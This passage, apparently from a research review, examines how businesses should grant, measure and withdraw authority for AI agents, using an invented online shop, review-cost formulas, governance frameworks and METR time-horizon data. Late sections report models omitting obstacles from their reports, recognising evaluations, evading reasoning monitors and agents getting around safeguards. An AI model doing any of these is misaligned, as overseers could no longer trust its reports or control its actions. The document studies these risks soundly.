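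The rule also applies to each action separately, so it can miss many small losses that add up. If a fraudster posts wording that reliably gets an $80 refund, 2,000 people might use it overnight and cost the shop $160,000, even though each refund would look too small to review. A total budget solves much of this problem. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the agent would have to stop after 25 of these refunds.

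*AESP* (Wang, 2026) combines limits of this kind in a payment protocol for agents. Before each payment, software checks the amount, the recipient and the remaining budget, among other things, and flags first payments for review. A payment that fails a check goes to a person for approval. Wang predicts that the checks will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions and hold up no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but leaves both predictions for later testing.

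### Why permissions should attach to actions

If an agent has one permission level for everything, that level will be too strict for order lookups or too loose for bank details. Armesto and Kolb instead define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside it if four conditions hold:

- The agent has understood the request correctly.
- It is relying on acceptable evidence.
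- It is using a permitted method.
- It has the authority to act.

An agent's permissions can depend on the action it takes, even when the content is the same. An agent may be allowed to draft an email but not to send it, or to isolate a hacked computer but not to delete its data.

An agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for more severe actions. In their risk-sensitive version, the agent may act alone only if:

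Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*)

Here *R* is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. They do not give a value for α, but the review rule suggests one. If any failure of the four conditions causes the loss *L*, then *p* is one minus the agent's confidence, and acting without review is cheaper when that confidence is at least 1 − *c*/(*dL*). With the shop's invented figures, this threshold is 97.7% for the refund and 99.97% for the bank details.

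Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Adopters should therefore not accept an agent's own claim to be 99.97% sure. For actions with severe consequences, a fixed rule is safer than the agent's estimate.

Armesto and Kolb show how such rules might give an agent that rebooks business trips different authority for different steps of the same job. If a domestic flight is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 extra, the agent may hold the fare and draft a notification. It asks about a fare increase close to the $200 cap. It must not buy a ticket or alter an international itinerary without approval.

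Actions that are each permitted on their own can still be harmful together. A company might let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add constraints on whole sequences of actions, including limits on cumulative risk. Their paper reports no new test of the idea, and both are executives at a company that develops agent systems.

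Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, start with the question of whether a job needs an agent at all. Their Agency Justification Record is a document that a team completes before choosing the software. It has six criteria:

1. The steps are hard to specify in advance.
2. The material is unstructured or ambiguous.
3. The work involves acting in other systems.
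4. Someone can detect poor progress before it does harm.
5. The team can bound the risk.
6. The agent should beat a simpler alternative by a margin that the team sets beforehand.

Two invented examples show how the record works. An agent that comments on code changes fails four of the six criteria. The work is safe enough, but it is so predictable that a language model without an agent's autonomy could do it. Low risk alone is therefore not a reason to use an agent. An agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge meets all six criteria, provided that it reduces delays and medication-record errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

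The record also lists grounds for automatic rejection, including irreversible or high-stakes actions. Taken literally, that would rule out the hospital agent, since a medication error can kill someone. Arora and colleagues accept the agent because a clinician has to sign off, so this ground for rejection makes sense only if it applies to what the agent may do without approval.

Their second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sets out these permissions in three tiers. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders. The policy also specifies when the agent must stop, for example when missing chart data remains unresolved for two hours. Arora and colleagues developed both documents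 in consultation with two senior practitioners and have not yet tested them on real systems.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance is closer to practice, partly because it includes cases from companies that use agents. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and, after feedback from more than 60 companies, version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

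The framework divides risk into impact and likelihood, which roughly correspond to *L* and *p*. Impact depends on the field of use, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of actions it is allowed to take and how easily they can be undone. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the task's complexity and exposure to outside systems. IMDA also counts two factors that are easy to overlook when rating a single action: an agent from an outside supplier may be harder to inspect, and several agents working together may behave in ways that tests of each one would not reveal.

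IMDA recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and lists making payments among its examples. Requiring approval for every payment would conflict with the review rule. If the shop paid 1,000 refunds of $80 a month, reviewing them all would cost $1,500 to prevent $320 of loss, and would take up attention that employees need for the bank details. IMDA also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval, which would suit the shop better. The framework has no formula for choosing the amount and leaves each organisation to judge how much remaining risk it can tolerate.

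One of its cases comes from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases. A reviewer audits a selection of the fully automated requests every two weeks.

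Password resets and access requests are probably not fully reversible, although Dayos considers every action in the automated group to be. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, Dayos can reset it again but cannot recover data the impostor has already copied. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, but an impostor would confirm it, and a fortnightly audit could come far too late. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs by replacing its old system, but the case includes no error rate to show whether the tiers are right.

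### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that fully autonomous agents are too dangerous to build. The four researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

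Below the highest level of autonomy, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that nobody foresaw, or override the controls on it. Mitchell and colleagues also compared benefits and risks for a list of values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that more autonomy can make agents more helpful, but they find no clear benefit from full autonomy and conclude that systems that leave people some control can offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

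The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for human control of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but a much weaker one for supervising an agent that sorts invoices. The analysis is also qualitative, with no estimate of how likely the harms are and no comparison with the mistakes of people doing the same work.

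Which tasks can be handed over depends a good deal on what "fully autonomous" means, and Mitchell and colleagues define this highest level in two ways. One definition is creating and running new code, which would cover an ordinary coding agent working in a sealed test environment. The other is writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a much narrower and more dangerous category.

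The strongest reply is that people can control an agent without approving each of its actions. Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules rather than every decision. For example, a coding agent could work overnight without any approvals in an environment with no network access, no customer data and a fixed computing budget. The worst it could do is waste the budget and produce bad code that someone rejects in the morning.

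Requiring a person to approve each action may not provide much control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. They want designers to support human overseers better rather than remove them. But if they are right, human approval is a weaker safeguard than the 2025 paper's emphasis on human control might suggest.

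This reply works only if the agent cannot get around the limits. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent might devise a way around a safeguard, and Wang acknowledges the same weakness in the payment protocol. If an agent can reach the software that signs payments directly, the spending checks no longer protect anyone. IMDA therefore prefers to block an agent's access to a tool rather than give it written instructions not to use it.

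*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the more modest claim that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings is too risky at this stage of development. That leaves room for more autonomy later, whereas Mitchell and colleagues think people should always keep some control. Their view is right under the narrow definition. If an agent can change its own limits or prevent people from stopping it, nobody can set an upper bound on the possible loss, so the review rule has no usable value for *L*. Under the broad definition, their view would also forbid the coding agent in its sealed environment, and the case for that is weak. The shop can let its agent pay refunds alone, but the spending limit and the off switch have to be in a part of the payment system that the agent cannot change.

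## How much evidence of reliability is enough?

The online shop's employee has reviewed 400 of the agent's refund drafts and changed none. That record may be long enough to let the agent pay $80 refunds without review. It is far too short to let the agent change suppliers' bank details unreviewed, because one mistake there can cost $40,000, and a failure too rare to show up in 400 runs can still be too frequent to accept.

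### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *q* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen runs this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

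| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The upper limit only excludes failure rates so high that the clean record would have been unlikely. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero.

With the figures invented for the shop, reviewing an $80 refund is worthwhile only if more than about 2.3% of refunds are wrong. If the employee read all 400 drafts, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.75%, and the shop can stop reviewing these refunds. If she stopped reading after the first fifty, the limit is 5.8%, and review might still be worthwhile. The record is still useful after a single failure, but the shop then needs about 475 runs instead of 300 to support an error rate below 1%.

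For the bank details, review remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 1 in 3,200. Showing that would take about 9,600 error-free changes, or 80 years for a shop that makes ten a month.

Even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 actions will fail about every ten days if it performs 1,000 a day. The shop can't observe enough successes to rule out severe failures, so it has to limit the damage they can do. It could hold the first payment to any new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. This protects the $40,000 however often the agent makes the mistake.

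A developer with many customers could gather evidence faster, collecting 30,000 runs in a day. But those runs would come from other people's work, and a failure would count only if somebody noticed and reported it.

Deliberate testing can establish reliability with far fewer requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the shop sends the agent 300 fake fraudulent requests, all of which it refuses. Its failure rate on fraud is then below 1%, so fraud should cause fewer than one failure in 100,000 requests overall. Establishing that would take about 300,000 ordinary requests. But the fakes have to resemble what real fraudsters will write, and they provide no evidence about kinds of failure that nobody thought to test.

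### How errors compound

A job can involve dozens of steps, and one bad step may spoil it. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing a 50-step job without an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%. To complete 99% of such jobs without an error, the agent would have to get about 99.98% of its steps right, which is about one error in 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance of a good result rises to 95%. Such repairs seem to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure of task length, attributes agents' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

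An agent cannot undo some mistakes, such as emailing a customer's file to a stranger. The number of irreversible steps in a job may therefore matter more than its total length. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and only two of a job's 50 steps are irreversible, it has about a 98% chance of getting both right.

### METR's time horizons

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on software tasks, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

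The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quoted METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR first reported about 14 and a half hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a correction in March lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours, and that METR's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains no 80% figure.

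The first two rows below are METR's original figures, and the last two are calculations from them.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2 h 17 min | 14 h 30 min |
| 80% horizon | 25 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 80% horizon if errors were equally likely in every minute | 44 min | 4 h 40 min |
| 99% horizon, extending METR's type of curve | 29 seconds | 9 seconds |

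If errors were equally likely in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Both models' 80% horizons are shorter than that, so they fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

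The bottom row is not credible. It implies that Opus 4.6 is less dependable than GPT-5 on very short tasks, probably because the curve has been extended so far beyond the data used to fit it. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend but has not measured them. Someone deciding whether an agent may send payments needs to know about failure rates of one in a thousand or lower, which METR's horizons were not meant to measure.

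The published horizons are uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a post by METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) also estimated that the 80% figures should perhaps rise by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is hard to rule out.

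Other people's reanalyses support the general trend more than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

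METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result. The most important difference for delegation may be that very few of the tasks are "punishing", a point that Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes from METR's own paper. An agent can usually fail and try again, but the shop's agent can't do that with a payment it has already sent. The benchmark does show that newer models complete harder software tasks, though not that they work safely, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it reveals almost nothing of substance.

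### Why a good record may mislead

An adopter's own record avoids many of these problems because it comes from the actual job. It can still mislead, often because people correct the agent's errors before anyone counts them. Suppose the shop's agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and the employee fixes four in five of those before sending them. The shop's payment log then shows an error rate of 1%. If the shop relies on that log and stops having the employee check refunds, the rate rises to 5%. Programmers who steer a coding agent through a session similarly struggle to tell how much of the result was the agent's work.

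The remedy is to save the agent's proposal before anyone edits it, and to count a job as a success only if the agent completed it without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports roughly this kind of figure for the company's own research. It estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%.

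An adopter should also avoid relying on the agent's account of how the work went. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to its safety documentation as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the shop's agent cannot open the courier's photograph and leaves that out of its summary, the employee will record the refund as well supported when it was not.

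A record can also stop applying because the work changes. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded without help on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Someone who had seen only the monitoring would badly overestimate how well the agents write that code. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap between benchmarks and work at the research organisation Epoch AI. The six models tested on Epoch's own tasks included the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and none of the six met its standard for employees.

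Sometimes giving an agent more authority changes its work. When the shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, the agent gets larger claims, and fraudsters who would not bother with $50 may start to write in. The agent earned its clean record when there was less to steal, so that record may not show how well it will handle the new claims.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to present conditions. In Shajari's example, a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets and lets it trade alone. When the market is later severely disrupted, the test results are still accurate but no longer justify the permission, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit or requires a person's approval. Any order the agent queued under the old limit must be authorised again before it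 takes effect. Shajari tested this mechanism with a simulated broker, which shows that the software can enforce such a rule but not that it would prevent losses in a real market. The mechanism also works only if someone recorded which market conditions the original evidence assumed.

A new model version raises the same problem, but it is easy to miss because the agent may keep its name, login and all its permissions. Shajari argues that an agent should not keep its authority after such a change merely because its identity has stayed the same. He applies this to agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory as they work. These agents can change without any announcement from the developer.

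A newer model can fall short of the old one's record in some respects, even though newer models are usually more capable. For example, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model acts as intended. But OpenAI also observed that it had become easier to talk into forbidden behaviour, and adjusted its refusals in response. A shop that switched versions based on the overall results could have missed this weakness, which matters a good deal when strangers write to the agent all day.

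The old record is still useful after an update. The shop can run its 400 saved complaints through the new version, with payments disconnected, and compare the new drafts with the old ones. This takes an afternoon rather than months, although it tests only the kinds of complaint that customers have already sent.

Finally, the 3/*n* limit assumes independent runs, but an agent's failures are often correlated. Two copies of the same model are likely to misread a clause the same way, whereas two employees may misread it for different reasons. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 30 complaints, ten times each, and records 300 successes. If the agent always responds to a given complaint in the same way, the shop has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest this is a realistic concern, since all of its runs ended the same way on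 two-thirds of the tasks in that range.

Correlation also affects when failures happen. A hundred employees who each make one mistake a year will spread those mistakes over the year, but a hundred copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the morning a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. Even if the average failure rate is identical, the shop needs enough cash to survive a hundred mistakes at once.

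### Does good conduct at low stakes predict conduct at high stakes?

Staged delegation assumes that an agent which handles small matters well will probably handle large ones well too. This is often reasonable, because reading an order number or finding a delivery address is the same task whether the order is worth $50 or $5,000. If an agent often gets it wrong, the errors will show up on small orders, where they cost less.

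The assumption fails when something about high stakes changes the agent's behaviour. The cause may be ordinary. For example, an agent that misreads "$1,000" as $1 because of the comma will have a perfect record on amounts below $1,000.

A clean record is evidence against a flaw only if the flaw could have shown up in it. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent has a serious hidden flaw. If the flaw would spoil 1% of small refunds, 300 clean ones reduce that chance to about 0.05%. If the flaw appears only in payments above $10,000, the chance is still 1% after 300 clean small refunds, or even 300,000.

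Economists have studied a more troubling version, in which a partner behaves well in order to be trusted with more. Joel Watson analysed it in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his models, neither of two partners knows whether the other would rather cooperate or take advantage, and the amount at stake can grow over time. Starting small can make cooperation possible even between partners who are quite suspicious of each other, because an early betrayal gains the betrayer little and does the victim little harm.

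Whether small stakes also expose a bad partner depends on how quickly they grow. In a simplified version, a dishonest partner can cheat now and gain *s*, or wait for the next stage and gain *S*. Let δ be the chance, as the partner sees it, of reaching that stage, reduced somewhat if the partner is impatient. Waiting pays if:

δ*S* > *s*

If the shop raises the limit from $50 to $500, a dishonest partner will wait as long as δ is above 10%. If the limit goes from $50 to only $60, the partner will wait only if δ is above 83%. Small increases therefore give a dishonest partner more reason to cheat early, when cheating costs the shop little. The calculation leaves out whatever the partner earns by cooperating while it waits, which would make waiting more attractive.

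This theory describes some of the shop's customers rather well. A fraudster might make several honest purchases to build up a good history before claiming a $500 refund for a parcel that arrived. It is less clear that the theory describes an AI agent, because nothing in a refund record suggests that the agent wants money, plans ahead or knows what the next limit will be. For the same reason, the theory's reassuring claim that bad partners give themselves away early is doubtful. They do so only if they are impatient or fear losing their chance later, and the shop can't assume either about software. Starting small still has the more modest benefit that an early failure costs the shop little money.

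This worry is harder to dismiss as theoretical because there is evidence that models can recognise tests. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In thezvi's reading, the earlier model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so reading that reasoning is not a dependable way to find out whether a model has recognised a test.

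A model that recognises a test might still do what it would have done anyway. If it does behave differently, it isn't necessarily planning to deceive, since training could have made it more careful around anything that looks like an exam. thezvi suggests assuming that future Astra models will always recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. That is a sensible precaution for anyone designing a test, but the published comparison doesn't establish that the models will do so. It does establish that a clean result in an artificial test is weaker evidence than the 3/*n* limit implies, because that limit assumes the trials resemble the real work.

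The shop's small refunds are real work, so they avoid this problem, but the agent could still behave differently when the stakes are higher. It can tell a $50 refund from a $40,000 one without any special ability to spot tests, because the amount is written in the request.

The closest substitute for high-stakes experience is to have the agent process real requests without letting its decisions take effect. An employee could change the suppliers' bank details as usual while the agent, working from the same emails, records what it would have done. If nothing in the agent's instructions or tools reveals that its decisions won't take effect, this tests it on real high-stakes requests, and its mistakes do no harm. The method is still slow, because ten changes a month give only 120 trials in a year. If the agent gets every one right, the upper limit on its failure rate is 2.5%, about 80 times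 the rate at which the shop could stop reviewing the changes.

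## By what rule should an agent gain or lose authority?

The shop's owner can now collect evidence about her agent, but she still has to decide beforehand what record would earn it more authority and what record would reduce its authority. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages, from giving advice to largely independent work, and say that an agent should advance on demonstrated reliability. The shop has to turn that principle into numbers. Weber and Taneja (2026), who both work for a company called Pheo, come closest to doing so in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their rule covers both promotion and demotion.

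### The Digital Apprentice rule

In this scheme an agent has a separate tier for each skill, so the shop's agent could pay refunds alone while it still only drafts decisions on disputes. There are four tiers:

- Observe-only: the agent watches people work and produces nothing.
- Sandbox: it writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one.
- Draft: it prepares outputs for real use, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
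- Autonomous: it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person deals with exceptions.

Moving from observation to the sandbox takes only a person's permission after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the agent's record. The adopter divides the outputs for one skill into windows of equal size that don't overlap, and works out a correction rate for each window *W*:

ρ(*W*) = outputs in *W* that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in *W*

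The agent moves up a tier if it meets these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier ("net improvement").
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
3. If the adopter has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs reaches a set score.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Weber and Taneja compare windows three apart to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for progress. They give no values for the window size or the threshold. Suppose the shop chooses windows of 50 drafts and a threshold of 5%, and has no automatic scorer.

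| Window | Corrections | Rate | Lower than three windows earlier? | At or below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2% | Yes | Yes |

After 200 drafts the agent qualifies, and the manager may sign. But one correction in 50 drafts is weak evidence. By the same reasoning that gives the 3/*n* limit for a clean record, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 9%. An agent that got 9% of its drafts wrong, and never improved, would have about a 14% chance of qualifying at each check and a better than even chance of qualifying at least once in five successive checks. To lower the upper limit to 5%, the shop would need a window of about 93 drafts with only one correction.

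The threshold should also suit the job. For $80 refunds, 5% is too lenient, because review pays for itself above about 2.3%. The correction rate gives a reworded greeting the same weight as a refund to the wrong person, so the shop would do better to count the two separately.

An agent with no corrections in either window fails the first condition, because zero is not lower than zero. An agent that starts badly can therefore earn promotion while a flawless one cannot. The condition makes sense for a learner expected to make mistakes at first, but an adopter who cares only about present reliability could drop it and require a low upper limit instead.

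A more dangerous problem is that corrections also stop when the reviewer stops reading. If the shop's employee checks the first window carefully and then approves everything, the corrections might run 6, 0, 0, 0. That record passes both numerical tests by a wider margin than the genuine one did. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend that adopters monitor the reviewer's engagement and periodically test it with planted cases. The shop could slip a few deliberately wrong drafts into each window and discard the window if the employee misses them.

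An agent automatically loses its tier when the correction rate rises above a second limit or when the current work becomes too unfamiliar by the system's measure. To regain the tier, it has to meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation.

A decline in the agent's work is hardest to detect at the top tier, where the agent pays refunds alone and a person sees only the exceptions. The correction rate can stay near zero while quality falls, so the shop has to keep checking a random sample. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 refunds a month would cost about $75. If a bad update raised the error rate to 20%, the employee would probably find a wrong refund within the first week.

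Weber and Taneja's pilot did not test any of this. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, with one language model writing the answers and another scoring them. The average score was 0.717 when the system looked up an expert's material, and 0.957 after it had turned that material into structured guidance. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a different technique restored it. These scores measure the quality of the answers before anyone reviewed them, so it is still unknown whether the promotion rule picks out agents that are ready for more authority.

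### Team decisions and current evidence

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for teams that plan their work in short cycles, often two weeks. The team keeps a "delegation registry", a shared table that lists, for each type of task, its current tier, the person responsible, the evidence so far and the date of the last review. The starting tier depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check it, how much an error would matter and how well the agent has done that task before. If an error could do serious legal, financial or physical harm, the agent can never go above the second of four tiers, where a person reviews everything before delivery.

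In Bara's framework, an agent needs at least three cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third before it can move up. It also needs an error rate below the tier's limit and no critical errors, and the team must have time for whatever checking the new tier requires. With two-week cycles, all three promotions take at least 32 weeks. Bara describes these numbers as reasoned estimates and has not tested the framework in the field.

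Counting cycles is easy for a busy team, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent has done. In three cycles, the shop's agent would handle about 1,400 refunds but only about 14 changes to bank details. It would be better to require a minimum number of outputs, as well as a minimum period so that the record includes different customers and seasons.

Bara's most useful condition may be the one about time for checking. If the only employee who understands refunds goes on leave, the agent still works as well as before, but nobody would notice if it got worse. Under HAIF, the team would demote the agent until someone could resume the checks.

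Shajari's trading agent, by contrast, loses and regains authority automatically, but never exceeds a ceiling set by the person in charge. In the simulated test, the ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. In unfamiliar market conditions, the agent's limit dropped to $1,000, and it could only propose practice trades for a person to approve. It regained its former authority when conditions returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colours did not.

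Shajari also applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious one imposed the $1,000 limit and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. How much authority an agent should have therefore depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept, as well as on the evidence. His tests covered how an agent loses and regains authority, but not how it should gradually earn more than it has had before.

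The two designs also differ in how an agent regains authority. Shajari's agent can regain it automatically, while Weber and Taneja require a new human decision. Each rule seems right for a different cause of suspension. If the shop suspends refunds because the courier's tracking system is down, they can resume automatically when it works again. If the agent paid forty people twice, a week without another error proves little, and someone should find out why it happened before the agent regains authority.

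*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence from real operations. It describes agents that repair faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud network. To gain authority, an agent must, for a minimum period, stay within limits on five measures: its success rate, its speed, how often it acts wrongly or needlessly, how often the system reverses its actions, and how often people overrule it. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, and that fewer than 5% of cases involve a needless repair, none of which affected customers. These are one employee's figures for his own company's system. He does not report the number of promotions and demotions or compare the rule with any other, so the good results may be due more to the system's limits on damage and its automatic reversals than to the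 promotion rule.

### Why demotion should be quicker than promotion

Promoting an agent too late usually costs much less than demoting it too late. If the shop keeps reviewing 1,000 refunds a month when it no longer needs to, it wastes $1,500 a month. If an update makes the agent get half of its $80 refunds wrong, the shop loses about $1,300 a day, so two days of errors cost more than a month of unnecessary review.

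It also takes fewer refunds to show that the agent performs badly than the 300 clean ones needed to support an error rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, three errors would occur in only about one in a thousand batches of 20 refunds, so the shop has good grounds to act after seeing three in 20.

All of these rules make demotion easier than promotion, but they differ in speed. Under HAIF, any team member can demote an agent without approval, and a critical error leads to immediate demotion. A high rate of lesser errors leads to demotion only after two consecutive cycles, which could take four weeks. At $1,300 a day, the shop would lose more than $36,000 in that time. Malik describes automatic "circuit breakers", which reduce the agent's authority for one type of incident when its failure rate passes a limit, or return the whole system to only giving advice if failures rise everywhere.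 The shop could likewise stop all refunds within minutes if their number suddenly tripled, and investigate afterwards.

A demotion rule can be too sensitive, though. Suppose the shop demotes the agent whenever more than 5% of a 50-draft window needs correction, the same figure it uses for promotion. An agent with a steady error rate of 3% would exceed that limit in about one window in five by chance alone. With a 10% limit for demotion, this would happen in about one window in 250. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the agent from moving back and forth between tiers. A single severe error can still lead to immediate demotion.

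Quick demotion also has to leave the work in a safe state. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a customer's records may duplicate or lose them. For such jobs, the rule should specify whether the agent finishes the current step, reverses it or hands it to a named person.

### Why authority tends only to rise

Bara claims that organisations under pressure to be productive "ratchet delegation upward". He offers no data, but it is easy to see why this would happen in the shop. The monthly accounts show the manager the hours saved by a promotion, but the wrong refunds that review would have stopped go unnoticed until customers complain or the money runs short. Paying someone to check the agent also becomes harder to justify as the agent seems to work better.

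Demoting an agent also gets harder over time. Once the agent pays refunds alone, the employee who used to check them takes on other work. Bringing her back means dropping some of that work, and the manager who argued for the promotion has to admit that it went wrong. A permission without an end date also continues unless someone acts to withdraw it.

Bara proposes treating demotion as routine and free of blame. That would help, but it relies on people acting against the pressures he describes. An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard. If the agent's permission to pay refunds ended after six months unless the manager renewed it, the agent would lose authority when nobody acted. Renewal can become a formality too, so the manager should have to enter the latest sample results before the system accepts the renewal.

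A written history makes increases and decreases in an agent's authority easier to see. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that a team set autonomy for each class of task in a file that records every revision. In its example, routine software updates run for a quarter without incident, while two changes to the login system raise serious questions, so the team reconsiders the two permissions separately. If one setting had covered the whole agent, the good record on updates could have hidden the concerns about the login changes.

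### Doctors in training and new drivers

Medicine has promoted people in stages for much longer. Olle ten Cate, a researcher in medical education, developed the idea of an "entrustable professional activity", a unit of work such as admitting a patient or performing a particular procedure. A trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one within call, and eventually acts alone and supervises others. Trainees progress separately on each activity, much as Weber and Taneja's agent does on each skill. But supervisors also judge whether the trainee is honest about mistakes and knows when to ask for help, which a correction rate doesn't measure. The shop could test whether an agent knows when to ask for help by sending it complaints with missing information and counting how often it asks instead of guessing.

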